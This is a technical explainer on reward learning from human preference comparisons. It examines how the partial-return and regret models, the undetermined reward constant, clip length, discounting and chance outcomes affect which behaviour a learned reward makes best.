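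Ng, Harada and Russell had recommended V* as a potential because it makes every state value 0, which leaves the agent little to learn. Knox and colleagues tested this advantage in 2023 on 100 randomly generated grids, using rewards fitted to 100,000 noiseless regret-based labels, and found that agents learned faster from the fitted rewards than from the true ones. They also identified a pitfall, the loop problem described earlier, which arises when the fitted reward for the best action is not exactly 0 in every state. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to finish the task even when it should carry on. In 1,080 runs on small grids, they compared agents that treated the fitted numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted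 which would do better. As a partial remedy, they included clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step, which moved the best actions' numbers closer to 0 but not all the way. In the published version, Knox and colleagues conclude that in tasks of varying length, the mistaken assumption works only with this uncommon change to the data.

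## Tasks that can end early and the undetermined reward constant

Potential-based shaping changes the comparisons that the partial-return model predicts but not the best behaviour. Adding the same number to the reward of every step can change the best behaviour without changing the predicted comparisons between clips of equal length. For example, an agent that used to hurry to the goal may now avoid it.

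To see why, add a constant c to every reward. The partial return of an n-step clip rises by nc, so the gap between two such clips is

[R(A) + nc] − [R(B) + nc] = R(A) − R(B)

The model depends only on this gap, so the predicted probabilities and the loss on any set of answers stay the same. Knox and colleagues point out that this is true whether or not the answers are noisy. Comparisons between equally long clips therefore can't reveal c, however many are collected. The same holds with discounting, because both clips then gain c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

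The fitting procedure still ends up with some constant. Changing the constant doesn't change the loss, so its value depends on arbitrary details such as the starting values of the reward network.

Two small test tasks in *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) show how much can depend on c. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a terminal state and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should stay as long as possible in the first and leave at once in the second. But within each task, all clips of the same length have the same partial return, provided they don't run past the end of the episode. Someone who judges by partial return would therefore call every such pair a tie in both tasks, so a learner could not use these comparisons to distinguish the tasks.

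### When the constant matters

If every episode lasts T steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step raises every return by Tc, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in discounted tasks that never end, where every return rises by c/(1 − γ). In those tasks, adding the constant is a form of shaping, because a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state adds exactly c to each step. When episodes can end, the shaping theorem requires a potential of 0 in terminal states, so adding a constant no longer counts as shaping.

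If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, c acts as a reward or penalty for each extra step. Suppose an agent in the maze is five moves from the exit and receives −1 per move. The direct route has a return of −5, and a ten-move route has a return of −10. Adding c = 2 to each move's reward makes it +1, so the returns become 5 and 10, and an agent that never leaves collects reward without limit.

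A large reward at the goal may not prevent this. Suppose the reward is −1 for each ordinary move and 50 for arrival, with a discount factor of 0.999. Adding c = 1.1 to every reward changes these to 0.1 and 51.1. From five moves away, going straight to the goal is then worth about 51, while wandering forever is worth 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, compared with −1,000 under the true reward.

A constant that is too low makes the agent try to end the episode quickly, even if the ending is bad. Suppose the goal is ten moves away and a crash worth −50 is one move away. Without discounting, the true returns are 41 for the goal and −50 for the crash. Subtracting 20 from the reward at every step changes them to −159 and −70, so the agent crashes because that now has the higher return.

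*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same bias in some algorithms that learn from demonstrations. If reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, an agent with negative rewards will solve the task just to stop losing reward. Such tasks can't expose the bias, so the paper also uses tasks that can end in several ways, including one where the agent has to avoid lava.

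The regret model does not have this problem, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes their regret. For example, suppose an agent is one move from the exit, the discount factor is 0.9, and one clip shows the agent leaving while another shows it stepping away. With a reward of −1 per step, stepping away has a regret of 1.71, so the regret model gives the clip of leaving a 0.85 probability of being preferred. With a reward of +1 per step, leaving gives up all later rewards and has a regret of 9, so the probability falls to about 0.0001. The partial-return model gives 0.5 in both cases.

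### Training without clips that end early

Knox and colleagues ran into the problem before they fully understood it. They had asked people to compare three-step clips of a delivery van moving on a grid, in a game that ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep. In the first 1,437 comparisons, either both clips ended the game on the third step or neither ended it, so the two clips in a pair always contained the same number of steps of play.

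The researchers fitted one reward function to these answers with the partial-return model and another with the regret model. They worked out the best policy for each and scored it by the true reward, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. The policy from the regret model scored 0.999, and the one from the partial-return model −12.7.

A van that never finishes can score far worse than one driven at random. A random driver eventually hits a sheep or reaches the destination, but a van that avoids every ending receives −1 for each move indefinitely. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Knox and colleagues used in these tests, this adds up to −1,000, while hitting a sheep gives only −50. One would expect a score like −12.7 if the fitted reward had favoured driving on over finishing.

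Knox and colleagues then collected a second batch with two new kinds of pairs. Some pairs contained one clip that ended the game and one that did not. In others, both clips ended the game, but at different times. To make these, the researchers took a clip that ended on its third step, removed one or two steps from the beginning and added the same number of empty steps after the end. If the original three steps have rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, and an empty step has a reward of 0, the partial returns are

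- original clip: r₁ + r₂ + r₃
- one step earlier: r₂ + r₃ + 0
- two steps earlier: r₃ + 0 + 0

The partial returns of the original and the version that ends one step earlier differ by r₁, the reward of the step that the researchers removed. If that step was an ordinary move worth −1, the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the original with probability 0.27, compared with 0.73 if moves were worth +1. People's choices therefore indicate whether an additional move makes a clip better or worse. A constant c added to every reward no longer cancels, because it adds 3c to the original and only 2c to the shorter version.

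With both batches, a total of 1,812 comparisons, the partial-return learner also became nearly optimal. About a fifth of the comparisons came from the second batch (311 by the paper's count, although the totals give 375). To find out which of the new pairs had caused the improvement, Knox and colleagues removed only those with early-ending clips, and the scores were again −12.7 and 0.999. The pairs in which only one clip ended the game were not enough to produce the improvement, because both clips still contained three steps of play and the constant cancelled.

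The exact score means little because it comes from one fitted reward in one game, and the data didn't determine the constant. Another run might have found a better constant by luck. The failure also isn't evidence that people judge by regret, because the learner would have lacked the same information even if people had added up the rewards perfectly.

Knox and colleagues confirmed this with simulated labels on 100 randomly generated grids, training each learner on labels that followed its own preference model. The partial-return learner did worse without early-ending clips, even though its assumption about the labels was correct, while the regret learner seemed unaffected. They tuned the learning rate separately for each combination of learner and data, so badly chosen settings are an unlikely explanation.

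### What a reward of zero after the end assumes

The repair works only because Knox and colleagues set the reward for the empty steps after the end to 0. If the learner could choose that reward as well, it could add c to the empty steps too, and the constant would cancel again. With that reward set to 0, steps that people prefer to an empty step get a positive reward, and steps that they like less get a negative one.

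Knox and colleagues call this method imperfect. It adds an assumption that the comparisons do not contain and that may be false. For example, finishing a task may free the agent for other rewarding work, and people may take that into account.

Suppose someone values each step after the end at v, and a clip of n steps contains k steps of play. Its score for that person is

sum of rewards + (n − k)v = sum of (reward − v) + nv

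The last term is the same for both clips, so it cancels. A learner that fixes the reward after the end at 0 therefore recovers each reward minus v. If people think a van goes on to other work worth 2 per step after making its delivery, the learner infers that an ordinary move is worth −3 instead of −1.

That is the right answer if the van goes on to other work, since every extra move delays it. If the van parks instead, the learned reward overvalues speed. The van would accept a penalty of 2 to save one move, although saving a move is worth only 1. People may also value the time after a successful delivery more than the time after an accident, and a single fixed value can't represent both.

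The early-ending clips also help if people judge by regret. If the researchers removed an optimal step, both versions of the clip show equally good driving, so a person who judges by regret has no preference between them. A learner that assumes partial return fits this tie by giving the removed step a reward of 0. This helps explain why such clips moved the numbers learned for the best actions closer to 0 in the later study by Knox and colleagues.

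Without this anchor, the loop problem described earlier can arise. In the maze, the regret-based numbers are 0 for a step towards the exit and −2 for a step away from it. Adding 1.1 to each gives 1.1 and −0.9, so the agent gains 0.2 each time it goes back and forth.

### Averages, penalties and bounded outputs

Other researchers have set the constant without using early-ending clips. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero, and justified this by noting that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined". Where episodes can end, this amounts to assuming that an average step is worth exactly as much as having finished.

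That assumption can make an agent give up too soon. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each good step and 0 for each clumsy one, and its average is 0.5. It must now take ten clumsy steps to reach five good ones. The true return from carrying on is 5, but subtracting the average from each reward makes it 10 × (−0.5) + 5 × 0.5 = −2.5. If falling over ended the episode with no penalty, the robot would do better to fall. The average also rises as the robot improves, so the same step has a lower shifted reward later in training. Christiano and colleagues avoided these effects because none of their agents could end an episode.

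Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, faced the problem in a different form. Their method has no separate reward network. It learns action values and works out the reward that they imply for each step:

implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ × average of V(s′)

Here Q and V are the learned action and state values. Adding a constant to the implied rewards raises the action values but leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. Hejna and Sadigh explain that training could therefore keep increasing the values without converging. They add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squares of the implied rewards, which makes the solution unique. They also expect the penalty to discourage implausibly abrupt changes in reward and to keep rewards near zero, which other work had found helpful for learning.

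The constant c does not affect the fit to equal-length comparisons, so the penalty alone determines it. The sum of (r + c)² over the steps that the penalty covers is smallest when c is minus the average of r, which again makes the average reward zero. The zero point therefore depends on the data. If most of the recorded behaviour is good, a merely acceptable step gets a negative reward, and ending the episode becomes more attractive. Unlike a simple shift, the penalty also shrinks the differences between steps.

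In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues pass the output of each reward network through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, to make reward learning more stable. The bound limits how far the constant can drift but doesn't determine its value. If the fitted rewards run from −0.2 to 0.2, the learner can still shift them all up or down by almost 0.8, enough to make every reward positive or every reward negative. If fitting the answers requires large differences in reward, the rewards for the best and worst steps move towards 1 and −1, which leaves little room to shift them. Zero is then about halfway between the rewards for the best and worst steps, and the agent gains by prolonging any stretch that is better than this midpoint.

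The table shows how these methods apply to the maze, where every move has a true reward of −1, assuming that people judge by partial return.

| How the learner settles the constant | Learned reward per move | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | any number | leaves if the number is negative, stays if it is positive |
| Early-ending clips, with 0 after the end | −1 | takes the shortest route to the exit |
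| Average of zero | 0 | has no reason to leave or to stay |
| L2 penalty on rewards | 0 | has no reason to leave or to stay |
| tanh outputs | any number between −1 and 1 | leaves if the number is negative, stays if it is positive |

Knox and colleagues object that papers using these methods don't discuss what the choice of constant implies about people's wishes. This omission is harmless when the agent can't affect an episode's length. For example, PEBBLE's locomotion tasks always run for their full length, and a language model's episodes always have one step if its whole answer counts as a step.

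### Making every episode equally long

The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length. Christiano and colleagues fixed the length for a related reason: they had found that the conditions that end an episode reveal something about the task even when the reward is hidden. For instance, if an episode ends when a robot falls over, any positive constant is enough to teach the robot to stay on its feet, even without the human answers.

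Once the task no longer ends at the exit, the designer has to decide what happens there instead. Suppose the agent in the maze returns to the start whenever it reaches the exit. It then earns −1 on every step forever, whatever it does, so no behaviour is better than any other unless something else makes reaching the exit worthwhile.

In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In the Atari tasks, the game restarted after the agent lost, but the agent received no signal that an episode had ended. The scripted teacher subtracted a penalty at that point in every game except Pong. The size of these penalties determines how much risk the agent should take, so the result depends on the designer's judgment instead of the undetermined constant.

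When people gave the labels, they had to supply the penalty for dying themselves. The contractors were told that a clip in which the agent dies is "definitely bad", but that they should treat a clip that begins after the death as "purely average play". Because the system shifted the average reward to zero, this gave the time after a death a reward of roughly 0, the value that Knox and colleagues later set by hand.

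Fixed-length episodes are now the default in imitation, an open-source library by Gleave and colleagues of algorithms for learning from demonstrations and comparisons. The library stops with an error if a user trains the 2017 comparison method on episodes of varying length, unless they switch off the check. Its developers write in the documentation that two popular test tasks require the learner to discover only "a single bit: the sign of the reward". In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls, so any positive constant reward teaches the agent to balance it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative constant reward makes the agent try to get there.

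Equal-length comparisons do not determine this sign under the partial-return model. A learner that happens to start with the right sign can therefore appear to have learned the task from people's answers, while one that starts with the wrong sign can fail no matter how good the answers were.

Freire and colleagues observed this kind of accident in three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations. Two matched the expert in the task with +1 per step but did worse than random behaviour in the task with −1 per step. The third succeeded in the −1 task and failed in the +1 task. Someone who tested them on only one of the tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was better.

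The imitation library's developers accept some exceptions to the rule. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, the ending reveals very little of what the robot has to learn. They still ask researchers to disclose prominently that the ending provides information. They acknowledge that early endings tend to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent spends less time in situations where its actions no longer matter.

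Researchers who use a fixed episode length must still decide what happens after the task is over. Knox and colleagues describe their repair as a special case of this approach, in which episodes are infinitely long and the agent remains in an empty state after the task ends. They advise researchers who fix the length in some other way to explain how their choice biases which behaviour counts as best.

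## How the length of the clips changes the result

A constant added to every reward cancels only if both clips have the same number of steps. Suppose a clip of three steps is compared with a clip of five, and every step has a reward of −1. The partial returns are −3 and −5, so the partial-return model gives the shorter clip a 0.88 probability of being preferred. Adding 2 to every reward changes the partial returns to 3 and 5, and the shorter clip's probability falls to 0.12.

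Unequal clips can therefore determine the constant that equal clips leave open, but only if the difference in length means something to the person judging. It did in the early-ending clips from the delivery game, because fewer steps meant that the game ended sooner. It means nothing if the recording simply stopped earlier. Suppose both clips show a van driving well along the same road, one for three steps and the other for five. Most people would presumably call this a tie, and the regret model also predicts a tie, since both clips have a regret of 0. A learner that assumes partial return can fit the tie only by making three steps worth as much as five, which means a reward of 0 per step and therefore no incentive for the trained van to finish sooner.

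One alternative is to score a clip by its average reward per step, as Akrour and colleagues did for whole runs in 2011. Both of the van's clips then score −1, and a constant added to every step's reward cancels whatever the clips' lengths. But if both clips run from the same square all the way to the exit, the three-step trip is clearly better, even though the averages tie. Averaging also makes a bad event count for less in a longer clip. A ten-step clip with a crash worth −50 and nine moves worth −1 each has an average of −5.9. Adding ten more moves worth −1 each raises the average to −3.45, while the sum falls from −59 to −69.

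The sum is the better score for complete trips from the same start, and the average is often better for recordings cut at arbitrary points. Knox and colleagues avoid the choice by assuming that both clips in a pair are the same length. The clip with the higher sum then always has the higher average too, but the two scores give different predictions of how often people will choose it.

### Certainty that grows with every step

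Suppose the reward is 0.2 higher in clip A than in clip B at every step. The table shows the predicted probability that people prefer A. The middle column uses Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time.

| Steps per clip | Sum | Sum, with 10% random answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

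When rewards are summed, each extra step multiplies the odds in A's favour by 1.22, so the odds are about 7 to 1 after ten steps and 22,000 to 1 after fifty. People may well become surer as they see more of a steady difference, but summing implies that they do so at this specific rate. The clip-length experiments by Christiano and colleagues, Knox and colleagues, and Assmus and colleagues did not measure how people's certainty changes, so they provide no evidence for that rate.

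The number of steps in a clip also depends partly on how the simulator divides time. In the 2017 robotics tasks, every clip lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 steps in some tasks and 60 in others. If one clip has an advantage of 0.2 per step, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 0.95 over 15 steps and 0.999994 over 60, though the person watches for the same time.

If all clips have the same length, a wrong rate does little harm. Suppose 88% of people choose A however long the clips are. The learner infers an advantage of 2 per step from one-step clips, 0.2 from ten-step clips and 0.04 from fifty-step clips. These rewards differ only in scale, so they lead to the same best behaviour. The scale matters if the data mix clips of different lengths, because no single reward per step fits all the answers. It also matters if the designer adds the fitted reward to another reward, unless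 the system first rescales it to a fixed spread, as the 2017 system did.

Assmus and colleagues prevented this growth in some of their simulated labels. When a scripted teacher compared complete runs, they multiplied the difference in total reward by 10 and divided it by the number of steps, so the teacher in effect judged by average reward per step. An average advantage of 0.2 per step therefore gives a 0.88 probability of preferring the better run, whether the runs last 100 steps or 1,000.

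Near-certain answers also carry little information. Du, Winnicki and colleagues studied this effect in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), using ratings of single segments instead of comparisons. In their model, the probability that a segment gets a thumbs up is the logistic function of its total reward. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.2 per step and another earns 0.16. Over ten steps, the totals are 2 and 1.6, and the probabilities of a thumbs up are 0.88 and 0.83. Over fifty steps, the totals are 10 and 8. The better behaviour then gets a thumbs down about once in 22,000 ratings and the worse one about once in 3,000, so a learner would need thousands of ratings to notice any difference.

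Du and colleagues measured the cost of learning as the total reward that the agent loses, compared with optimal behaviour, while it is still learning. Their bound on this cost contains the factor

exp(segment length × largest reward per step / 2)

If the largest reward is 0.5, the factor is about 3.5 for segments of five steps, 148 for twenty and 72 billion for a hundred. They also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth at nearly this rate.

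In a simulation with nine states and 30,000 episodes of 100 steps, the learner's performance worsened very rapidly as the number of segments per episode fell from twenty to one. Finer splits also give the learner more ratings per episode, but this is probably not the main reason, because the number of segments hardly mattered when the learner received each segment's total reward, with some noise, instead of a thumbs up or down. The harm comes mainly from reducing a large total to a yes-or-no rating.

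This problem affects comparisons of two clips less, because the formula uses only the difference between their totals. Totals of 10 and 8 differ by 2, so the model predicts an 88% chance of choosing the first clip, which makes the choice quite informative. Comparisons of long clips become uninformative only when one clip is much better than the other.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same exponential factor in tasks with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also allowed an algorithm to cut episodes into segments of unequal length, and their guarantee is best when the segments are equal. Part of their bound is a sum in which each segment contributes 1 divided by the slope of the logistic function at that segment's largest possible total reward.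 If the largest reward per step is 0.5, two segments of ten steps contribute about 301, while segments of five and fifteen steps contribute about 1,824, because the longer segment loses far more information than the shorter one gains.

### Trade-offs that do not fit into a clip

Short clips can also leave out a choice that the agent has to make. Knox and colleagues constructed tasks in which no comparison of clips of a given length reveals the best behaviour if the labels are noiseless and follow partial return.

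In the simplest version, the clips are one step long. From its starting state, the agent can fail at once, which ends the episode, or take a route of two ordinary moves to the end. Suppose failing is worth −10, and consider two possible rewards for an ordinary move:

| | Ordinary move worth −4 | Ordinary move worth −6 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step clip of an ordinary move | −4 | −4 − 2 = −6 |
| One-step clip of failing | −10 | −10 |
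| Clip that a noiseless judge prefers | ordinary move | ordinary move |
| Return of the two-move route | −8 | −12 |
| Best behaviour from the start | take the route | fail at once |

The labels are the same in both columns, so the learner cannot tell whether the route is worth taking. Each move on it is better than failing, but two moves together may be worse than failing, and a one-step clip never shows two moves. Clips that end early do not help, because an empty step after the end has a reward of 0, which beats both kinds of move in either column.

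Clips of two steps would solve this particular problem. The judge would compare the full route, worth −8 or −12, with failing followed by an empty step, worth −10. But a longer route brings the problem back. Suppose the route takes three moves, failing is worth −12 and an ordinary move is worth either −3 or −5. Two ordinary moves total −6 or −10, so the judge would prefer them to failing in both cases. The whole route is worth −9 or −15, so the agent should take it in the first case and fail in the second. Knox and colleagues give a rule for building such a task for any fixed clip length by making the route one step longer than the clip.

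Noise in people's answers can help the learner recover the rewards. Under the logistic rule, people would mistakenly prefer failing to an ordinary move in about one in 400 one-step comparisons if the move is worth −4, and one in 56 if it is worth −6. With enough answers, and with empty steps to fix the constant, the learner could work out both rewards. However, Knox and colleagues call reliance on such precisely structured noise "an undesirable crutch".

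If people judge by regret, even noiseless one-step clips are enough. When an ordinary move is worth −4, the first move of the route has a regret of 0 and failing has a regret of 2, so people prefer the clip of the first move. When an ordinary move is worth −6, the regrets swap and people prefer the clip of failing. Their judgment already accounts for the rest of the route, so the clip doesn't need to show it.

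Under partial return, one-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor γ, with or without noise. Discounting leaves the first reward in a clip unchanged, so the partial return of a one-step clip is the same for every γ.

For example, suppose an agent can take 5 now and finish, or take 0 now and 6 on the next step. Waiting is worth 5.4 if γ = 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 4.8 if γ = 0.8. The rewards 5, 0 and 6 can be learned from one-step comparisons, but which choice is better cannot. It can be learned from comparisons of two-step clips, because the partial-return model predicts that people choose to wait with probability 0.60 when γ = 0.9 and 0.45 when γ = 0.8. The regret model gives the same two probabilities for one-step clips, because action values already include the discount.

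The missing discount factor is harmless for language models when each answer is treated as a complete one-step episode. It would matter in a long conversation, where the system might have to choose between giving a quick answer now and asking a question that leads to a better answer later. Rating single replies by their immediate reward would not show how much to discount the later reward. The designer can supply a discount factor separately, but cannot use the comparisons to check it.

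### Tests with shorter and longer clips

Christiano and colleagues compared single frames with clips in their robotics tasks, using 700 scripted labels for each. Single frames did much worse, and they estimate that matching the results for clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. They did not run this test on the Atari games, where the reward predictor needs several consecutive frames as input.

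More generally, they found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Each answer about a longer clip covers more behaviour, but the learner has to divide the credit from that one answer among more steps.

The best clip length depends on how long people take to compare clips. With very short clips, people needed some time just to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in this proportional range. They also found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

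Knox and colleagues later varied clip length in simulations on 30 small grid tasks. They generated clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 random moves, and datasets of 3 to 3,000 pairs. In each test, they used the same preference model to label the pairs and to learn a reward from them, then counted the tasks in which the resulting policy was nearly optimal.

The table shows the effect of length as Kendall's rank correlation, averaged over the seven dataset sizes. The correlation is 1 if every increase in length improves the result, −1 if every increase makes it worse, and about 0 if length has no consistent effect.

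| Labels and learner | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Longer clips clearly helped the partial-return learner when labels were noiseless, and helped it somewhat when they were noisy. For the regret learner, the correlation between clip length and performance was not statistically significant with noiseless labels. It was significant with noisy labels, but the improvement was too small to see in the plots. With noiseless labels, the regret learner did better than the partial-return learner at lengths up to 6, but at length 20 the two were similar and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead.

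The counterexamples would lead one to expect this pattern. A longer clip has room for more of the trade-offs that partial return can miss in a shorter one, while regret already includes what follows the clip. But the experiment did not isolate this cause. Knox and colleagues also mention a more general trade-off, that longer clips make it harder to assign credit but cover more combinations of events.

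The number of pairs stayed the same when the clips became longer, so a dataset of 20-step clips contained twenty times as many steps as one of single-step clips. The results therefore agree with the 2017 finding that longer clips help more per clip, but do not show whether they help more per step. The simulated judges also never got tired or lost track of a long clip, so the results may favour long clips more than a test with people would.

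### Choosing a length when people look ahead

Assmus and colleagues analysed clip length for people who forecast what comes after the clip. Their preference model is a variant of bootstrapped return. For a clip of L steps, the score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²r₍L₋₁₎ + γᴸ⁻¹ × forecast

The forecast covers the reward from the last action onwards if the agent continues to behave as it did in the clip, and may be wrong by up to ν. The SP3O algorithm estimates the gap between two clips' scores from repeated answers, then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, without fitting a reward function.

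If the forecasts are correct, clip length introduces no bias. Clips of any length then provably push the policy, on average, in the same direction as the full task would. This guarantee does not hold for a plain partial return.

With imperfect forecasts and a limited amount of footage, length does matter. Suppose people watch N steps in total, so that longer clips mean fewer clips. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in estimating a policy's value from the clips' scores is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

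[1 / (1 − γ)] × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

The first term grows with L because there are fewer clips to average over. The second shrinks because a longer clip shows more of the reward directly and puts the forecast further into the future, where discounting reduces its weight.

The table gives this limit for γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and a forecast error of up to 20, when the values can be as high as 100.

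| Steps of footage | L = 1 | L = 50 | L = 200 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 29.9 | 38.8 |
| 100,000 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.2 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

With little footage, sampling error dominates and the shortest clips have the lowest limit. With more footage, the clips can be longer, which reduces the reliance on forecasts. The formula assumes the learner can read the clips' scores directly, so it leaves out the information lost when people answer only yes or no. That loss was the main problem with long segments in Du and colleagues' work.

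Assmus and colleagues checked the formula's prediction on the simulated Cheetah, with runs of 1,000 steps. They tried eight clip lengths, from 5 to 40 steps, and six amounts of footage, from one sixteenth to twice their usual amount, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose steadily with the amount of footage, as predicted.

A program labelled the clips in this test. Its forecast for each clip was the discounted reward that the agent actually collected in the rest of the run, so its errors came from chance in that run and not from mistaken beliefs about what the agent would do. The test therefore supports the general trade-off but does not show which clip length suits human raters.

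Comparing clip lengths at an equal number of steps also favours short clips. About 90,000 steps of footage, the usual amount per update of the policy, made either 9,000 pairs of five-step clips or 1,125 pairs of forty-step clips, and the program gave 50 simulated answers to each pair. People would take longer to judge the 9,000 short pairs, because they need time to understand each new situation, as Christiano and colleagues found. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs very many answers and suggest using rule-based or AI judges.

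The main robotics experiments compared SP3O, using clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps, with three algorithms that learn from comparisons of complete runs. In each of the three tasks, at least one clip length beat all three algorithms when the runs were longest. The experiments matched the number of steps in the compared pairs so that neither approach gave the judge more to look at. But the scripted forecasts used rewards from after the end of each clip, so a label for a five-step clip could reflect hundreds of later steps. Short clips would lose this advantage if people could not forecast so well.

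Researchers trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity detector to judge either single sentences or complete continuations. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O, which used the sentences, did about as well as the better of the two methods it was compared with. When the limit rose to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while both other methods slowed down. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so SP3O got more comparisons from the same amount of text. Judging single sentences works for toxicity because a reader can usually recognise it in one sentence, whereas judging whether an argument holds together requires the whole passage.

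## A lucky gamble: chance outcomes in comparisons

A clip shows only one of the ways an action could have turned out, so it can mislead the learner even when it contains every step that matters. Knox and colleagues use this to give another proof that noiseless comparisons by partial return may not determine the best behaviour. In their example, an agent chooses once between a safe action, which earns 0, and a risky action, which has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. No further reward follows. The gamble is worth taking if the win is larger than 10.

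| | Win worth 9 | Win worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the gamble | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best action | safe | risky |
| Noiseless ranking by partial return | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
| Noiseless ranking by regret | safe, then win and loss tied | win and loss tied, then safe |

A judge who goes by partial return ranks the three possible clips in the same order for any positive win. A learner that sees only these labels therefore cannot tell a win of 9 from a win of 11, although the two lead to opposite behaviour. A judge who goes by regret ranks the clips differently for these two wins. If the win is 11, gambling is the right decision, so even the clip in which the agent loses 10 beats the safe one.

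Longer clips solved some of the problems in the previous section, but they don't help here because the agent gambles only once. If it could gamble repeatedly, a clip with one win and one loss would total −1 or 1, and comparing it with two safe choices would show which choice is better on average. Looking ahead doesn't help either, because no reward follows the gamble and bootstrapped return therefore equals partial return. Knox and colleagues add that regret has the same weakness if the effects of luck are left in, since it then ranks these clips by their outcomes.

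### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

Knox and colleagues explain the failure with the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. A ranking of outcomes is ordinal information, so any numbers in the same order represent it equally well. Rewards of 9, 0 and −10 match the ranking in the table, and so do rewards of 1,000, 0 and −1. Deciding whether to gamble requires cardinal information, which includes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Here the decision depends on whether winning is further above the safe outcome than losing is below it.

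Preferences between lotteries provide this information. Suppose someone who cares only about the average chooses between a safe 0 and a lottery that wins with probability p and otherwise loses 10. If the win is 11, the lottery is the better choice once p exceeds 10/21, or 0.48. If the win is 9, p has to exceed 10/19, or 0.53. The probability at which the person switches shows where the safe outcome lies between the loss and the win. A single question about the lottery with even odds would distinguish the two cases, because 0.5 lies between the two switching points.

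Under the logistic rule, the learner could in principle also work out whether the win is larger than the loss by counting mistakes in noisy comparisons of single outcomes, as with the one-step clips in the previous section. People would wrongly choose the safe clip over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. They would wrongly choose a loss of 10 over the safe clip about once in 22,000.

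In practice, this would take an enormous number of answers. If every reward were a tenth as large, a few thousand would be enough, because people would reject the win in 25% or 29% of comparisons and accept the loss in 27%. But the method also needs people's mistakes to follow the logistic rule exactly. If they answered at random 10% of the time, the rate assumed in the 2017 experiments, they would reject the original wins of 11 and 9 in about 5.00% and 5.01% of comparisons, and detecting the difference would take millions of answers.

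### How luck turns into reward

In the gamble above, the learner could at least assign separate rewards to winning and losing. Many reward models base the reward only on the state and the action, so they give the risky action the same reward whether it wins or loses.

Suppose a gamble wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise, and the alternative is a safe 0. Its average value is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1

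People who follow the partial-return model prefer a winning clip to the safe one with probability 0.731, and practically never prefer a losing clip. Over many comparisons, they therefore choose the gamble in a proportion of

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.658

of cases. The fit is best when the predicted probability equals this proportion, so the learned reward for gambling, relative to the safe action, is

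ln(0.658 / 0.342) = 0.65

An agent trained on this reward gambles every time and loses 4.1 on average. Each rater correctly reported which clip had earned more, but the learner averages their answers instead of the payoffs. The answers don't record how much more a clip earned, so a disastrous clip counts for no more than a clearly bad one.

| Gamble, compared with a safe 0 | Average value | Share of choices | Learned reward |
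|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 1 (90%), loses 50 (10%) | −4.1 | 66% | +0.65 |
| Wins 1 (90%), loses 5,000 (10%) | −499.1 | 66% | +0.65 |
| Wins 50 (10%), loses 1 (90%) | +4.1 | 34% | −0.65 |

As the second row shows, making the loss a hundred times larger does not change the learned reward. If the win is 1 and the loss is too large for anyone to prefer it, the learned reward is positive whenever the gamble succeeds more than 68% of the time. The error is larger with noiseless labels, because people would then choose the first gamble in 90% of comparisons, giving a learned reward of 2.20. The size of the win would not affect the learned reward either.

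The learner thus overrates actions that usually bring a small gain and occasionally a disaster, and underrates actions that usually bring a small loss and occasionally a huge gain. Buying a lottery ticket, the usual example of a bad decision that partial return can favour and the one Knox and colleagues use, becomes attractive only if winners are overrepresented in the clips. A clip of a winning ticket is preferred to a clip of someone keeping the money, but nearly all tickets lose, so a representative set of clips would correctly give buying a ticket a negative reward. A driver who overtakes on blind bends would be a better example, because nearly every clip shows the car arriving sooner.

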